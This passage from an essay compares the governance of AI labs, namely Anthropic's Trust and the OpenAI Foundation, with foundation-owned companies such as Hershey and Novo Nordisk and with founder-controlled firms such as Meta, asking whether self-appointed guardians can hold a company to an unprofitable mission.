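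Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies also replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than other companies. They see this as long-term thinking, but the low turnover of managers could also be a sign of entrenchment. In a *Corrigendum* (2019), they disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped pay for the research project behind the study.

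Defenders of the Trust can fairly cite the Danish foundations as evidence that people who choose their own successors and have no money at stake don't necessarily ruin a business, even over several decades. But the foundations had an easier task than Anthropic's trustees, because they rarely had to choose between their purpose and their company's profits.

### When profit pays for the mission

The Hershey Trust controls about 80% of the votes at the American chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income from the company to support a school. Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees' sole duty is to maintain that income. A decision that costs Hershey $100 million leaves less money for both the pupils and the other shareholders. The trustees would break their duty if they appointed directors who put another cause ahead of profit.

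The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has four purposes. One is to give the company a stable basis for its business, which the Foundation largely does by keeping control. The other three are to support medical research, hospital work on diabetes, and scientific and humanitarian causes, all of which requires money from the company.

By contrast, an AI lab's guardians may have to give up sales to serve the mission directly, for example by delaying a dangerous model. Fried and Reiter cite a distinction by the law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg between companies that nonprofits own to raise money and companies that nonprofits control to keep them to a social purpose. Hershey is in the first group and OpenAI is in the second, so Hershey's good relations with its investors shouldn't reassure OpenAI's investors.

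The OpenAI Foundation is a mixture of the two because of its large stake in the company. Hansmann and Thomsen expected a charitable purpose to make foundation directors care more about profit, since any extra profit could go to a good cause. If they were right, the Foundation's wealth could gradually make it behave more like Hershey's trustees.

In 2002 the trustees of the trust that controls Hershey planned to sell its controlling stake, and the company's share price jumped. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to protect the local community, and the trustees gave up the sale. Klick and Sitkoff used the episode to argue that control by the trust was inefficient. Hansmann and Thomsen object that their argument rests on one event at one company, and that Hershey's shares easily beat its industry and the wider market over the surrounding four years. Share prices can't show whether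 keeping the company in the community was worth the cost.

### A foundation that replaced the board

Novo Nordisk shows how quickly a company's controlling foundation can act. By October 2025 its shares had fallen 56% in a year, as its rival Eli Lilly took the lead in weight-loss drugs. *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025) reports that the board and the Foundation disagreed about how far and how fast to change the company's leadership. The board wanted to add a few people with new skills, while the Foundation wanted a much larger overhaul.

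The Novo Nordisk Foundation had 77% of the company's votes, according to Asianet Newsable. The company's chair, Helge Lund, cited that majority when he explained why the board had called a shareholder meeting, according to Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave*. Lund and six other directors stepped down on 14 November (Novo Nordisk, 2025), 24 days after the dispute became public. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the Foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, replaced Lund.

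OpenAI's nonprofit directors also had full legal control in 2023, but their decision to fire Sam Altman lasted less than five days. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had a replacement ready, and it wanted a faster commercial recovery, as other shareholders plausibly did too. Its success shows that a self-appointed body can use its votes decisively when profits are falling, but is little evidence of whether such a body could prevail if it wanted the company to make less money.

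Critics can point out that the Foundation acted only after the shares had lost more than half their value, though it had the votes to replace the board earlier. Sørensen called the old board's slowness "a huge failure." By becoming chair himself, he also became one of the people the Foundation is supposed to oversee.

### Founders with nobody above the board

Meta shows that a founder can resist investors without a trust. In 2022 its shares lost nearly two thirds of their value, and its virtual reality division lost more than $13 billion. Mark Zuckerberg, whom the other shareholders could not replace, kept the project going. But he cut 11,000 jobs that November, soon after an investor published a letter calling for cuts. The falling share price may have influenced him, even though the investor could not outvote him.

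Elon Musk held most of the votes at SpaceX before it listed in June 2026, but it hasn't been public long enough to have much of a record. As a rough comparison, SpaceX's listing raised nearly as much without a body to protect its mission as Anthropic raised with its Trust, so the Trust evidently didn't deter many investors.

Founders with enough votes could protect an AI lab's mission from investors by themselves. A body like the Trust could also protect it from the founders, or after they have gone. Zuckerberg can change Meta's priorities whenever he likes, but Anthropic's trustees could use the directors they choose to stop its founders from abandoning the mission.

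Comparing how Anthropic and Meta behave today therefore can't show how much difference the Trust makes. If Anthropic is more careful, that may be because its founders care more about safety, which is also why they created the Trust. The studies of founder control have the same selection problem. The comparison would be more useful if Anthropic's founders left and the Trust had to deal with managers who didn't share their views. The Danish companies are closest to that situation, since many of their founders died long ago.

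### Measuring whether a company kept its mission

The studies of founders and foundations measured returns, valuations, profits and survival, none of which shows whether a company kept its mission. A company can survive for a century by dropping every promise that reduces its profits, and one that keeps such a promise might look badly run by these measures. Ben & Jerry's had guardians whose mission conflicted with profit, but it is a single case.

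A researcher could get closer to an answer by listing the dated safety promises of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI and checking which ones each company kept when doing so was expensive. Five companies are too few for reliable statistics, and those that promised least would find their promises easiest to keep. The most informative cases would be decisions on which the guardians and the executives are known to have disagreed.

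Denmark could supply a larger sample of foundation-controlled companies. The foundations have written charters, and some founders may have asked for things that cost money, such as keeping a factory in their home town. Researchers could check whether later directors honoured those wishes, which would test whether a self-appointed board can hold a company to an unprofitable purpose after its founder has gone.
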